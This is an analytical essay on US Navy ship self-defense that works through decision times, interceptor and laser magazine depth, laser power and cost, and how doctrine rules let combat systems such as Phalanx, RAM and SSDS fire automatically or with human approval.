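In this formula, *r* is the distance at which the crew wants to stop the missile, *v* is the missile's speed, and *u* is the average speed of whatever the ship fires at it.

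The crew of a gun that hits at 1.5 kilometers can wait a long time before firing. The slower missile reaches that distance about 87 seconds after crossing the horizon, and the faster one after about 31. The shells take roughly a second and a half to get there, and the crew would want to start firing a little early, so in practice they have to decide a few seconds sooner.

A RAM must launch much earlier to meet its target at 9 kilometers. At an average of 600 meters per second, it flies for 15 seconds, which leaves the crew about 47 seconds to launch against the slower missile and about 7 against the faster one. Gizmodo's *SeaRAM Outfits the Navy’s Favorite Gatling Gun with Homing Missiles* gives RAM's speed as Mach 2, or about 680 meters per second, so an average of 600 is plausible but perhaps generous. The National Research Council's figures for the 2001 version work out to an average of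 about 500 meters per second over 5 kilometers. At that speed, the crew would have about 44 seconds against the slower missile and 4 against the faster one.

The crew must therefore decide earlier to use the longer-range weapon's extra reach. Each additional kilometer of intercept distance shortens the decision time by 5 seconds against the slower missile and 2.8 seconds against the faster one, because the target travels less distance before the intercept and the RAM travels more.

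A crew does not have to fire at maximum range, however. A RAM aimed to meet its target at 1.5 kilometers can launch after about 85 or 28 seconds, almost as late as the gun can fire. Replacing Phalanx with RAM therefore takes almost no decision time from the crew, and it lets them fire earlier if they want to intercept the target farther from the ship.

### What a closer intercept costs

The main reason to fire early is to leave time for a second shot. Suppose the crew needs 3 seconds to see that a RAM has missed and then launches another at once. If the first intercept attempt is at 9 kilometers, the crew can try again against the slower incoming missile at about 5.4, 3.0 and 1.4 kilometers, for four attempts in all. Against the faster one, it can try only once more, at about 2.7 kilometers.

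If the crew instead waits to make the first intercept at 3 kilometers, it gains 30 seconds to decide about the slower missile but has only two attempts. For the faster missile, it gains 17 seconds but has only one attempt. Three seconds after a miss, that missile would be about 450 meters from the ship, closer than RAM's best intercept distances. The gun would be little help, because the National Research Council rated its effectiveness as low within half a kilometer.

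Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, put numbers on the value of another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of stopping the missile in *M* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

If a weapon works 80 percent of the time, the chance of failure is one in five after one attempt, one in 25 after two, and one in 125 after three. Prengaman and colleagues, engineers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that worked on RAM, estimated that a ship typically needs about a 99.5 percent chance of defeating each missile, which in practice takes about three engagements by the same weapon or different ones. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a bad track that spoils the first shot might also spoil the second, so the benefit of extra attempts is probably smaller.

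A crew short of time can also launch two RAMs 3 seconds apart without waiting to see whether the first one hits. This keeps most of the benefit of a second shot but uses two missiles on targets that one would have stopped.

Late intercepts also bring the wreckage closer to the ship. In 1993, Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* that short detection ranges, slow reactions and slow interceptors together lead to very short-range intercepts, whose debris could damage the ship. Ousborne argued that improving only one of the three would not be enough. The formula supports this for the faster target. An interceptor that averaged 900 meters per second instead of 600 would extend the 7-second window at 9 kilometers to 12 seconds, which is useful but still gives a person very little time to decide.

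### Shorter warning and a 15-second decision

The Navy does not publish how far away its radars detect particular missiles, but the distance is often shorter than the distance to the geometric horizon. Ousborne lists small radar reflections and the clutter of echoes near land among the causes.

After first detecting a missile, the combat system also needs more than one radar echo to establish a firm track, and many ship radars take several seconds to turn once. If a radar turned once every 5 seconds and the system needed three echoes, one per turn, the faster missile would fly 8.5 kilometers between the first echo and the third. Prengaman and colleagues describe a remedy in the Ship Self-Defense System, the combat system on US carriers and amphibious ships. Its software can assign a doubtful track to a fire-control radar, such as the one on the Phalanx mount, which updates much faster and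 can confirm the track quickly.

Clutter lengthens the delay, because the software has to wait for more evidence or risk firing at nothing. During the system's sea trials in 1997, a layer of air trapped the radar's pulses near the surface, and echoes from several hundred miles away looked like objects near the ship. The system still took its test targets from detection to engagement automatically, but only by using speed measurements to separate real targets from false ones.

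Prengaman and colleagues put the effective horizon against sea-skimmers at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometers), two-thirds of the figure in the example. A missile flying at half a nautical mile per second would hit the ship 20 seconds after crossing that horizon. They say a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, and conclude that a person cannot approve each shot in such a case. The table shows how the windows change with the shorter horizon.

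| Weapon and intercept distance | Track at 27.6 km, target at 300 m/s | Track at 27.6 km, target at 850 m/s | Track at 18.5 km, target at 300 m/s | Track at 18.5 km, target at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, 1.5 km (ignoring the shells' flight) | 87 s | 31 s | 57 s | 20 s |
| RAM, 3 km | 77 s | 24 s | 47 s | 13 s |
| RAM, 5 km | 67 s | 18 s | 37 s | 8 s |
| RAM, 9 km | 47 s | 7 s | 17 s | not possible |

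The crew has time for a 15-second decision in every case involving the slower missile, though with only 2 seconds to spare if they detect it late and want to stop it at 9 kilometers. Against the faster missile, a decision that long removes most of the advantage of a RAM. If tracking begins at 18.5 kilometers, a RAM launched instantly would meet the target at about 7.7 kilometers, and a second attempt would be possible at about 2.1 kilometers. After a 15-second decision, the first intercept would be at about 2.4 kilometers, with no time for another. The case for letting the combat system fire by itself is therefore strong for supersonic missiles and those detected late, but much weaker for a single subsonic missile detected in good time.

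The shorter horizon is also roughly the distance at which Phalanx's search radar detects a missile. SeaRAM uses the same radar, so a SeaRAM working alone may have only the shorter windows, even when the ship's main radar can detect missiles farther away. It could not use its full range against the faster missile unless another sensor supplied an earlier track.

The 15-second figure calls for some caution because Prengaman and colleagues cite no experiment for it and were explaining the need for an automatic system that their laboratory had helped design. An alert crew that expects an attack may need less time, and a crew on a quiet patrol may need far more. Other Navy sources give times on a similar scale. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a passage from a Navy training manual, allows less than a minute between first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. In the example with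 the shorter horizon, the slower missile takes 62 seconds to reach the ship. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, calls reaction time the critical factor in defense against the most advanced missiles, and concludes from the attack on USS *Stark* that a ship may have to respond instantly even in peacetime.

A crew can have more time to decide if someone else sees the attack first. Whitely describes a fictional night action in which several ships pool their radar measurements. When an aircraft leaves the civilian traffic, the system relabels it from assumed friendly to assumed hostile, then to hostile when it launches missiles. The officers have time to evaluate the targets and approve some of the shots before automatic fire destroys the last targets. Seeing the launch can do much to identify a missile before it reaches the ship's own horizon.

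Prengaman and colleagues also acknowledge that an automatic system saves those 15 seconds but may make a wrong decision to fire, with little or no time for anyone to stop it.

### A laser and a line of drones

A laser can engage only one target at a time, so the time it leaves for a decision depends on how many targets are waiting. Suppose the beam must stay on each drone for 5 seconds, consistent with the earlier estimates for thin skins, and the mount needs 3 seconds to turn and settle on each new one. Suppose also that the laser can damage a drone from 4 kilometers away and the crew wants nothing to come closer than half a kilometer.

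A group of drones flying at 50 meters per second crosses those 3.5 kilometers in 70 seconds. At 8 seconds each, the laser can disable eight, and the last one falls about 800 meters from the ship. Missiles flying at 300 meters per second cross in under 12 seconds, which leaves time to disable only one. Even that is optimistic, because a missile coming head-on usually needs a longer dwell than a drone. At 850 meters per second, the crossing takes about 4 seconds, less than one dwell.

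The figure of eight drones depends heavily on the assumptions:

- Doubling the dwell to 10 seconds reduces it to five.
- Starting at 1 mile instead of 4 kilometers reduces it to two. The Congressional Research Service gives the general range of Navy lasers as about one mile to perhaps, eventually, a few miles.
- If the drones arrive in single file, more than 400 meters apart, the laser can dispose of each before the next comes into range and can keep going for as long as it has power and cooling.

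An attacker would therefore want the drones to arrive together, preferably from different directions. Taylor (2021), in *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Study*, simulated a shipboard laser facing swarms of 50 to 200 drones. Swarms that spread out across the laser's field of fire did better than tight clusters because the mount had to turn farther between targets. In Taylor's plotted runs with 100 drones, the ship survived a compact cluster but was lost to a line. The simulated laser must have destroyed drones faster, or from farther away, than the one in the example, but turning time still decided some outcomes.

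The order of targets matters too. When Taylor added armored decoys to the swarm, a laser that always shot the nearest drone wasted its time on them and the ship was lost. The results improved greatly when the laser ignored the decoys and shot the armed drones. This works only if a person or software can tell the two apart in time. Hock and Weinberg (2025), in *Modelling performance of uncrewed autonomous system swarms against directed energy weapon systems*, study the attacker's side. They vary the mix of armed drones, better-protected drones and unarmed decoys to find the combination that delays the laser most, since a long enough delay lets some of the swarm through. In the example above, an unarmed decoy takes up the same 8 seconds of the laser's time as a drone carrying explosives.

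Identifying the drones adds to this queue unless the crew finishes before the laser has to start. If the ship detects a single drone at 10 kilometers, the crew has about three minutes before the laser must start, enough to study the drone's picture, call it on the radio and ask other ships about it. If eight drones arrive together, the laser has to start as soon as they come within 4 kilometers, which leaves the crew two minutes for all of them, or 15 seconds each. With sixteen drones, the crew would have seven and a half seconds for each, and the laser could not stop them all.

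Even the 15 seconds may be unrealistic, because the best camera for examining a drone is often the laser's own telescope. In the Naval Postgraduate School's test equipment, a wide-angle heat camera and the laser telescope swivel together on one mount, so an operator cannot examine the next drone while the beam is burning the current one. If each drone needed 15 seconds of study through the telescope after it came within range, then 8 seconds for the laser to turn and burn it, the laser would stop three drones instead of eight. The crew could avoid this delay by using a separate camera or judging the whole formation at once.

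### Does a weapon that acts at the speed of light need to fire by itself?

A faster weapon can start later and still stop its target in time, so its speed by itself gives the crew longer to decide. People often claim that lasers work too fast to leave room for a person, and that a navy that buys them must therefore accept full automation, but this confuses the speed of the ship's weapon with the speed of the attack.

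A laser gives the crew little more time to decide than an interceptor does, because the beam's dwell time replaces the interceptor's flight time. A RAM averaging 600 meters per second needs 6.7 seconds to reach a target 4 kilometers away. A laser beam arrives almost at once but has to stay on the target for 5 seconds, so the crew can give the order less than 2 seconds later. A laser has to start earlier than a gun. To stop the slower missile by the time it is 1.5 kilometers away, the laser would have to start about 82 seconds after the missile crossed the horizon, while the gun's shells could leave about 4 seconds after that. Taylor lists a "lightspeed effect" among the advantages of lasers, but counts fine tracking and dwell time among their limitations.

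Preparing to fire a laser also takes time. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers*, the operator has to compare the drone's picture with reference images to identify its type, and work out which way it is facing, before choosing an aimpoint. A blurred picture slows this down, and in silhouette a drone flying straight at the ship looks the same as one flying straight away.

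The school's researchers are trying to automate these steps. They trained image-recognition software on 100,000 computer-generated pictures and about 77,000 photographs of a scale model of one type of drone, the Reaper, and used radar data to settle which way the drone was heading. The software made the fewest errors when trained on the photographs alone. It may not be reliable for other drones. When the school described the project, the Navy's engineers at Dahlgren had the software running in their tracking system but had not yet demonstrated it in the field.

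The project aims to have the operator supervise the tracking instead of steering it by hand. The Naval Postgraduate School cites swarms and very fast missiles as the reasons, but these would put the same pressure on a crew armed with guns or missiles. The software would also choose where on the drone to aim. Whether to shoot is a separate decision, so a navy could automate all of the aiming and still have a person approve each target.

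Other work on lasers has aimed at helping operators decide. Scott reports in *NSWC Dahlgren develops decision aid for high-energy laser fire control* that engineers at Dahlgren built an AI-based decision aid that should make sailors' responses faster and more accurate. NAVSEA quotes one of the engineers as saying that user tests confirmed that people and software did better together than separately. *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes an algorithm that predicted the outcome of simulated engagements with 96 percent accuracy from the types and numbers of drones and the laser's firing strategy. Real battles are harder to predict than simulations, but such a tool could spare an officer from working out the order of targets while the swarm closes in.

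The number of targets is therefore a better argument for automation than the speed of a laser beam. A single slow drone leaves the crew minutes to decide, so letting the laser fire unsupervised gains them almost nothing. When eight drones are in range at once, every second spent approving a target is lost from the 70 seconds in which the laser can engage them.

The dwell also gives the operator a chance to correct a mistake, which crews did not have after launching the 2001 version of RAM. An operator who realizes in the first second or two that the target is a friendly drone can switch off the beam, possibly before it does serious damage, though a light plastic drone may already be falling.

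## How many targets a ship can engage before it runs out

Magazine depth is the number of engagements a weapon can make before the crew has to reload it or wait for it to cool or recharge. US warships fired nearly 400 missiles and shells in 15 months of fighting in the Red Sea, according to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Navy has worried about running out ever since. Guns and missile launchers start each attack with a fixed number of shots, but a laser can keep firing as long as it has power, cooling and working optics, so its magazine depth is harder to count.

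### Shells and missiles on the mount

Phalanx can engage roughly five to ten targets before its magazine is empty, if one burst is enough for each. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, which last about 20 seconds at the higher rate of fire and 31 seconds at the lower, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Costs $3,500 Per Second In Ammo To Fire*. A typical two-second burst at the higher rate uses 150 rounds, so the gun has about ten bursts. The National Research Council credited it with only five bursts, of 500 rounds each. That burst size cannot be right for the current mount, because five would take 2,500 rounds, but five bursts of about four seconds would fit. The newer cartridge may make the magazine last slightly longer. Its manufacturer says the shots spread 40 percent less than the old ones, and a tighter burst needs fewer rounds for the same chance of a hit.

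Sailors reload the gun, SeaRAM (11 missiles) and the Mk 49 launcher (21 missiles) by hand on deck, which they can hardly do under attack, so a crew can count only on the ammunition already loaded.

A US destroyer fires its larger interceptors from vertical launch cells, of which it has 90 or 96. The crew can refill an empty RAM launcher during a lull if the ship carries spare missiles, but it cannot reload the cells under way. To reload them, the ship has to withdraw to a port or a calm anchorage, which may be hundreds of miles from the fighting.

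### Firing in pairs

The number of missiles is also the number of targets only if the crew fires one at each. The Congressional Research Service notes that a ship may sometimes have to fire two interceptors at an incoming missile. The earlier formula for repeated attempts also applies to a salvo. If each of *n* missiles has a probability *p* of destroying the target, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

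1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A second missile raises the chance from 50 to 75 percent when *p* is 0.5, and from 90 to 99 percent when *p* is 0.9. The table shows how each way of firing affects the two launchers' loads, using an illustrative *p* of 0.8.

| Way of firing | Chance of stopping each target | Targets covered by SeaRAM | Targets covered by a Mk 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile | 80% | 11 | 21 |
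| Two together | 96% | 5 | 10 |
| Three together | 99.2% | 3 | 7 |
| One, then a second only after a miss | 96% | about 9 | about 17 |

Firing two missiles at each target halves the number of targets the ship can engage and leaves one missile over, but it can still be the right choice. Against five incoming missiles, a SeaRAM that fired one at each would stop all five only 33 percent of the time, while firing in pairs would stop all five 82 percent of the time. Against eleven, firing in pairs would leave most of them unengaged.

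If a crew waits to see whether the first missile hits before firing a second, it gets the same 96 percent chance of a hit with an average of 1.2 missiles per target instead of two. Saving missiles is therefore a second reason, besides the chance of another shot, to detect and engage a target early. A crew that decides late has to fire missiles in pairs and so runs out sooner.

### The "infinite magazine"

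Admiral Caudle said he wanted to move point defense to directed energy because "it has an infinite magazine" (Trevithick and Seck, 2026, *Trump Class Battleships Could Get Megawatt Lasers*). Elsewhere, Trevithick more carefully calls the magazine essentially unlimited as long as the ship has enough power and cooling.

A laser turns only part of its electricity into light. In Defense One's *U.S. Navy develops stronger lasers* (2017), Donald Klick of DRS, a supplier of ship power systems, says a 150-kilowatt laser would consume 450 kilowatts. At the same efficiency, a 60-kilowatt laser draws 180 kilowatts while it fires, so a five-second shot uses 900 kilojoules, or a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. That is very little energy, but the ship has to supply it quickly. The same article cites a Naval Postgraduate School paper that found few ships could sustain a high-powered laser without extra energy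 storage, which it called an "energy magazine."

Suppose a ship with such a magazine can spare only 60 kilowatts for its 60-kilowatt laser and stores 10 megajoules to supply the rest of the power the laser draws. If each drone again takes 8 seconds, 5 of them with the beam on, the laser uses 900 kilojoules per drone while the ship supplies 480, so the store loses 420. The store runs down after 23 drones, or about three minutes. After that, the laser can fire only once every 15 seconds.

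If the same ship has a 300-kilowatt laser and each missile needs 3.5 seconds of the beam, each shot uses about 3,150 kilojoules. The store holds enough energy for three missiles, after which the laser has to wait more than 50 seconds between shots. A larger store would take up more space and add weight. Woehrman's *Power Systems Analysis of a Directed Energy Weapon System for Naval Platforms* therefore treats stored energy as a primary limit on a laser's engagements, much as the magazine limits a gun or missile launcher.

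Weather also reduces the number of shots. *Modeling Energy Storage Requirements for High-Energy Lasers on Navy Ships*, a thesis, simulates how visibility and the temperature of the air and sea change the dwell time against missiles, drones and fast boats, and therefore how much energy storage a ship needs. If haze doubled the dwell time in the drone example to 10 seconds, the store would run down after nine drones instead of 23.

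A laser turns the electricity it doesn't convert to light into heat, so a 60-kilowatt laser that is one-third efficient produces 120 kilowatts of heat while it fires. If the ship's cooling plant can remove only 60 kilowatts, the laser can fire for no more than half the time on average, unless a tank of coolant absorbs the excess heat and the crew chills the coolant later. In *Power System and Energy Storage Models for Laser Integration on Naval Platforms*, Gattozzi, Herbst and colleagues describe these sudden demands for power and cooling as a significant challenge, particularly when a navy adds a laser to an existing ship.

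Public accounts of HELIOS and DragonFire do not give how long either weapon can fire without a break. DragonFire's 300 or more shots in spring 2025 were spread over several weeks, which left plenty of time for cooling and repairs.

A laser can also break. Trevithick points out that salt water and rough seas are hard on its optics. If a RAM fails, the ship loses one shot, but a damaged mirror may cause it to lose all of the laser's remaining shots. Replacement parts may be slow to arrive. The Navy funded a project, which ended in 2025, to speed up production of laser optics and fast-steering mirrors, which it called highly critical and difficult to manufacture.

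Even with unlimited power and perfect optics, a laser that needs 8 seconds per target can disable only three drones in half a minute. In that time, a SeaRAM launching every 3 seconds can fire all 11 of its missiles. The laser needs about a minute and a half to disable 11 drones, and just under three minutes to pass the 21 missiles of a Mk 49. If drones kept arriving one after another for an hour, it could disable 450. Caudle's phrase therefore describes a laser fairly well when it faces scattered drones over weeks, but poorly in a single large raid.

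Caudle acknowledged some of this in the same conversation, saying that moisture makes targeting difficult and that the main challenge was fitting enough power into a ship rather than the power of the laser itself.

### Little power to spare on the newest destroyers

Both current versions of the *Arleigh Burke* destroyer are short of electrical power. NAVSEA describes the 450-volt system on the older Flight IIA ships as near capacity, with little room for future lasers. The newer Flight III has a 4,160-volt system, but the Navy designed it to meet the new radar's greater demand, so the added capacity does not necessarily leave more spare power. The lack of spare power was Rear Admiral Boxall's concern about fitting the HELIOS laser to these ships.

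Jon Miller, an executive at Leonardo DRS Naval Power Systems, told Janes that the current destroyers were "pretty well maxed out." His company sells power equipment and could benefit from that conclusion, but the Navy's own statements support it.

USS *Preble*, a Flight IIA ship, nevertheless carries HELIOS. At the efficiency Klick described, that laser would draw about 180 kilowatts, and a 300-kilowatt laser would draw about 900. The power shortage is worse during an attack, because the ship needs full power for its radar while it fires the laser. The crew could switch off other equipment, or the Navy could install energy storage that recharges between attacks. In his May 2026 testimony, quoted by Keller, Caudle asked for research into compact storage and cooling for this purpose.

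A new ship can be designed with spare capacity for lasers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG(X) Next-Generation Destroyer Program* (2026), the Navy envisaged its next destroyer with more space, weight allowance, electricity and cooling than the Flight III, partly so that it could carry them.

### How many missiles a laser has to replace

The 116 RAMs in the Navy's fiscal 2027 request would cost $119.2 million, or about $1.03 million each, according to the Department of War. TWZ's *What The Navy's Ship-Launched Missiles Actually Cost* gives $950,000 per missile, based on earlier budgets. A Phalanx round costs $45.84, so a two-second burst costs nearly $7,000 and a full magazine about $71,000.

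In October 2021 the US Navy estimated the cost of a laser shot at $1.15 for a 60-kilowatt weapon and $9.20 for a 480-kilowatt one. Both the cost and the power rise eightfold, which suggests that the estimate covers only the energy for a shot of fixed length. The UK Ministry of Defence gives £10 a shot for DragonFire, roughly ten times the American figure for a laser of similar power, so the two governments are probably including different costs. Both figures are tiny compared with the price of a missile.

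The laser itself is expensive. The Navy's estimate rises from about $100 million for a 60-kilowatt weapon to as much as $200 million for one of 250 kilowatts, with a wide margin of error. The number of engagements that repay the purchase is:

*N* = *C* / (*mk* − *s*)

*C* is the price of the installed laser, *m* the number of interceptors it saves per target, *k* the price of each interceptor and *s* the cost of a laser shot.

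| Installed laser | What it saves on each target | Engagements to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 kW, $100 million | One RAM, about $1 million | 100 |
| 60 kW, $100 million | Two RAMs, about $2 million | 50 |
| 250 kW, $200 million | One RAM, about $1 million | 200 |
| 60 kW, $100 million | One Tamir interceptor, about $50,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 kW, $100 million | One Phalanx burst, about $6,900 | about 14,500 |

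How long a laser takes to pay for itself depends almost entirely on the price of the missile it replaces. Responsible Statecraft, an advocacy site, compares RAM with Tamir, the missile in Israel's naval C-Dome system, and puts Tamir's price at $50,000. If the US Navy bought an interceptor that cheap, a laser would take 20 times as long to pay for itself as it does when it replaces RAM.

A hundred engagements is a lot for one ship. USS *Spruance* destroyed 16 targets on its 2026 deployment. Even if a laser had destroyed all 16, it would need more than six such deployments to pay for itself, and the ship's longer-range weapons would have destroyed some of those targets before they came within a laser's range.

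The calculation favors the laser by assuming that every shot succeeds and that the laser can stop anything a RAM can. At 60 kilowatts it cannot stop most anti-ship missiles, so the ship still needs its RAM launcher or gun. The calculation also omits the laser's maintenance, training and spare parts, which the Navy said it had little basis for estimating because it had never run a laser as a full acquisition program. The missile prices also leave out development and upkeep. Schuh (2025) argues in *The Hidden Cost of a Missile* that such comparisons should include the direct costs of using each weapon but exclude costs common to both, such as the satellites that serve the whole force.

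The comparison also leaves out factors that favor the laser. The Navy estimated that other shipboard weapon systems cost $70 million to $150 million to buy. A laser that replaced one of those might add little to the total price, or even lower it, and would quickly repay any extra cost. On *Preble*, however, the laser supplements the Phalanx. A laser also saves missiles that the Navy cannot replace quickly, even with more money. A hundred RAMs would be most of the 116 the Navy requested for a year.

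Caudle told Congress that every vertical launch cell holding a defensive missile is a lost chance for a long-range strike. Laser Wars' *The Navy’s Long Cruise to a Laser Fleet* tries to estimate the share of cells used for defense in the *Gerald R. Ford* carrier group, whose nine escorts fired 207 Tomahawk strike missiles at Iran in 2026. If each escort had 96 cells, that was about one cell in four, and the article infers that the ships may have committed the rest to self-defense. The inference is weak because the ships may have carried Tomahawks they did not fire, and some cells may have held anti-submarine rockets.

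RAM and Phalanx don't use the ship's vertical launch cells, so replacing either with a laser doesn't free any. A laser saves cells only if it takes over targets that the ship would otherwise engage with its larger missiles, usually at much longer range. So the captain would have to let drones come within a few kilometers and trust the laser to stop them.

### Scarcity and the decision to fire

When shots are few and expensive, a commander has a reason to hold fire until sure of the target, or to review each launch. Cheap laser shots take that reason away. How strong it is depends on the stakes, which a simple comparison of average losses can show. Let *q* be the chance that an approaching object will destroy the ship unless the crew fires, *L* the loss if it does, *H* the harm of destroying an innocent object by mistake and *c* the cost of the shot. If the shot always works, firing is better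 on average when:

*q* > (*c* + *H*) / (*L* + *H*)

If *L* is $2 billion, roughly the value of a destroyer in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, and *H* is zero for now, a $1 million missile is worth firing at anything with more than a one-in-2,000 chance of destroying the ship. The missile's price alone should therefore give a captain little reason to hesitate.

The risk of running out is a much better reason to hesitate than the missile's price. Suppose that firing this missile creates a 5 percent chance that the ship will later need a missile and have none. Firing it then has an expected cost of 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million, and the crew should fire only if the chance of a real attack is above 5 percent. An officer with two missiles left should therefore be more selective than one with twenty, even though each missile costs the same.

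For a laser with ample power and no other targets waiting, *c* is close to zero, but the harm of a mistake is unchanged. If the crew considers shooting down the wrong aircraft as bad as losing the ship, *H* equals *L*, and firing makes sense only when the probability of a real attack is above about 50 percent, whether the shot costs $1 or $1 million.

This argument is about what crews have reason to do, and the available evidence of what they actually do is indirect. CSIS expects operators to choose the cheapest weapon that will work, other things being equal. Schuh replies in effect that no captain would risk a ship and hundreds of sailors on the cheapest option. In 2024 General Erik Kurilla, then the US commander in the Middle East, told Congress that he would love to shoot down drones with directed energy instead of expensive missiles, but that letting one hit a $2 billion ship would be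 worse. All three were discussing which weapon to use against a threat, and none reports a crew that held fire on a doubtful target to save a missile or fired more freely because the shot was cheap.

When many drones arrive together, a crew using a laser has plenty of shots but too little time to fire them. That is a reason to approve targets quickly or in groups, whereas a shortage of missiles is a reason to review each shot more carefully.

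Cheaper shots could lead crews to fire more often and so make more mistakes, even if they were just as careful. A crew that misidentifies one in a hundred of the targets it fires at can expect one mistake in ten years if it fires ten times a year, but one every year if a laser leads it to fire a hundred times a year. To keep mistakes as rare as before, it would have to misidentify only one target in a thousand.

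## Who or what gives permission to fire

A crew can approve each shot as the target approaches, or it can set rules beforehand and let software fire at any target that meets them. Phalanx, SeaRAM and the Mk 49 launcher can all fire under such rules. In public accounts of shipboard lasers, a person ordered every shot, though software is taking over more of the other work involved in firing.

### Phalanx and SeaRAM: permission by mode

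Sailors can control Phalanx from a local panel or from the combat information center, according to the U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000). When they put the gun in automatic mode, they give it permission to fire at objects that nobody on board has seen yet. This permission covers anything that passes the gun's tests of speed and heading, and it lasts until someone changes the mode or orders the gun to hold fire. In manual mode, the operator gives permission one target at a time.

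The crew therefore makes most of the decision to fire when it chooses the mode, often before knowing whether anyone will attack. Leaving the gun in manual near busy air lanes protects passing aircraft but relies on an operator's reactions. Waiting for signs of an attack before switching to automatic avoids some of that risk, but an attack may come without warning. The accidents involving *Jarrett* and *Yugiri* show that Phalanx can hit the wrong object in either mode.

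SeaRAM probably offers the same choice, because its decision software comes from the gun. Neither the U.S. Navy nor DOT&E explains how the crew switches SeaRAM between modes or which mode is normal on patrol.

An order to hold fire also achieves less with SeaRAM than with Phalanx. If the order comes four seconds into an engagement, it can still cut short a Phalanx burst. By then, a SeaRAM launching every three seconds has already fired two missiles, which the crew may be unable to call back.

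### The Mk 49: permission by written rule

The Mk 49 cannot find targets itself, so permission to launch comes through the ship's combat system. The crew enters rules, called doctrine statements, that specify which tracks the system should engage and with how much human involvement. The system orders the launch itself under an automatic rule, but under a semi-automatic rule it only recommends a launch and an officer orders it.

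According to Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, doctrine also includes what the crew knows before any radar contact about who the likely enemy is, what weapons it has and how it tends to attack. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for technical manuals, describes how the crew inserts doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The automation thus starts from a judgment the crew made, possibly hours before the target appeared.

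In the fictional night action that Whitely describes, the tactical action officers, who run the fight from each ship's combat information center, wrote the rules. They had entered them as statements earlier that evening, based on the group commander's instructions and what they knew about the threat and how the ships' weapons might interfere with one another. One ship, which was outside the group's data network, survived because its combat system automatically launched a RAM at a missile that had got past the other defenses.

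Prengaman and colleagues published an example of a statement for the Ship Self-Defense System. The table puts its main lines in plainer words.

| Criterion | RAM | Phalanx | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of track | Air | Air | Air |
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any sensor |
| Invalid replies to a coded friend-or-foe challenge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
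| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | Left open |
| Response setting | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Human involvement | Automatic | Automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Missiles authorized | 2 | – | – |

Officers can also specify the target's altitude and how close to the ship its path must pass. They assign each statement to a sector around the ship, so they can allow automatic fire toward the open sea and require approval for fire toward a coast with an airport.

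A minimum speed of 500 knots (257 meters per second) allows automatic fire at most anti-ship missiles but excludes helicopters, light aircraft and slow drones. To let RAM fire automatically at a drone flying at 100 knots, officers would have to lower the minimum, which would also allow automatic fire at many harmless aircraft. A fairly safe rule is therefore much harder to write for drones than for missiles, and drones are the targets most likely to arrive in large numbers.

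#### How sure the system must be

The response setting determines how strong the evidence for a track must be before the system acts on it. A few stray echoes may line up by chance and look like an approaching missile. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, score each track by how rarely this would happen:

quality = log₁₀(*T*)

*T* is the average number of hours between false tracks that look equally good. A track of a standard that stray echoes produce once in 24 hours scores 1.38. The score rises with each new echo that appears where the software expects one. The size of the increase depends on *P*, the chance that a stray echo would have landed there anyway:

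*P* = 1 − (1 − *A*/*G*)^*N*

Here *A* is the size of the window in which the software predicts the next echo will appear, *G* is the size of the whole region it monitors, and *N* is the number of echoes in that region during one turn of the radar. If the window fills one ten-thousandth of the region and there are 100 echoes, *P* is about 1 percent. With 1,000 echoes, as might happen near a cluttered coast, *P* is nearly 10 percent, so each new echo is weaker evidence.

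The score needed depends on what the system is about to do. Prengaman and colleagues accept one false alert to the operators every 24 hours and one false recommendation to fire every *x* hours, where *x* is classified. They accept an automatic Phalanx burst at a false track only once every 10*x* hours, and an automatic missile launch only once every 100*x* hours. The designers reasoned that an error is less acceptable when it can do more damage or cost more.

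So on a ship with this combat system, automatic fire must pass a stricter test if RAM replaces Phalanx. But officers can relax the test with a quick-reaction setting, which allows automatic fire at the score required for a recommendation. That lets in 100 times as many false tracks as the normal setting for missiles.

#### From track to launch

In an invented example, officers apply the RAM column of the table to the sector east of the ship and require the target's path to pass within a nautical mile. Suppose *x* is 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The system then needs a score of 4 to recommend firing, 5 to fire Phalanx automatically and 6 to launch RAM automatically. A missile appears 24 kilometers to the east, flying straight at the ship at 300 meters per second. The search radar turns once every 5 seconds. Suppose also that *P* is 1 percent and that each new echo makes a false track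 of that standard 100 times rarer, and so adds 2 to the score.

| Time | Distance | Score | Such false tracks occur once in | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 24.0 km | 1.38 | 24 hours | Alerts the operators |
| 5 s | 22.5 km | 3.38 | 100 days | Keeps tracking |
| 10 s | 21.0 km | 5.38 | 27 years | Recommends firing |
| 15 s | 19.5 km | 7.38 | 2,700 years | Orders a RAM launch |

At 15 seconds, the system checks the other conditions in the statement. The track comes from radar, lies in the eastern sector, exceeds 500 knots and will pass close enough. Its identity is unknown, and it has failed one coded challenge. Every condition holds, so the system orders an engagement with up to two missiles.

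A RAM averaging 600 meters per second has to launch at 35 seconds to meet the target 9 kilometers away. An officer watching the display therefore has 20 seconds to cancel the order. The officer could also have approved the shot by hand, because a 15-second decision starting at the recommendation would have ended at 25 seconds. In this case the automatic rule helps the ship only if the officer is slow or distracted.

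A missile flying at 850 meters per second would be only 11.3 kilometers away when its score passed 6. The RAM would have to launch immediately, leaving nobody time to cancel, and would meet the missile at about 4.7 kilometers. On the quick-reaction setting, the RAM would launch one echo earlier and intercept at about 6.4 kilometers. Waiting for another echo to gain confidence brings the intercept about 1.8 kilometers closer to the ship, unless a faster fire-control radar supplies that echo sooner.

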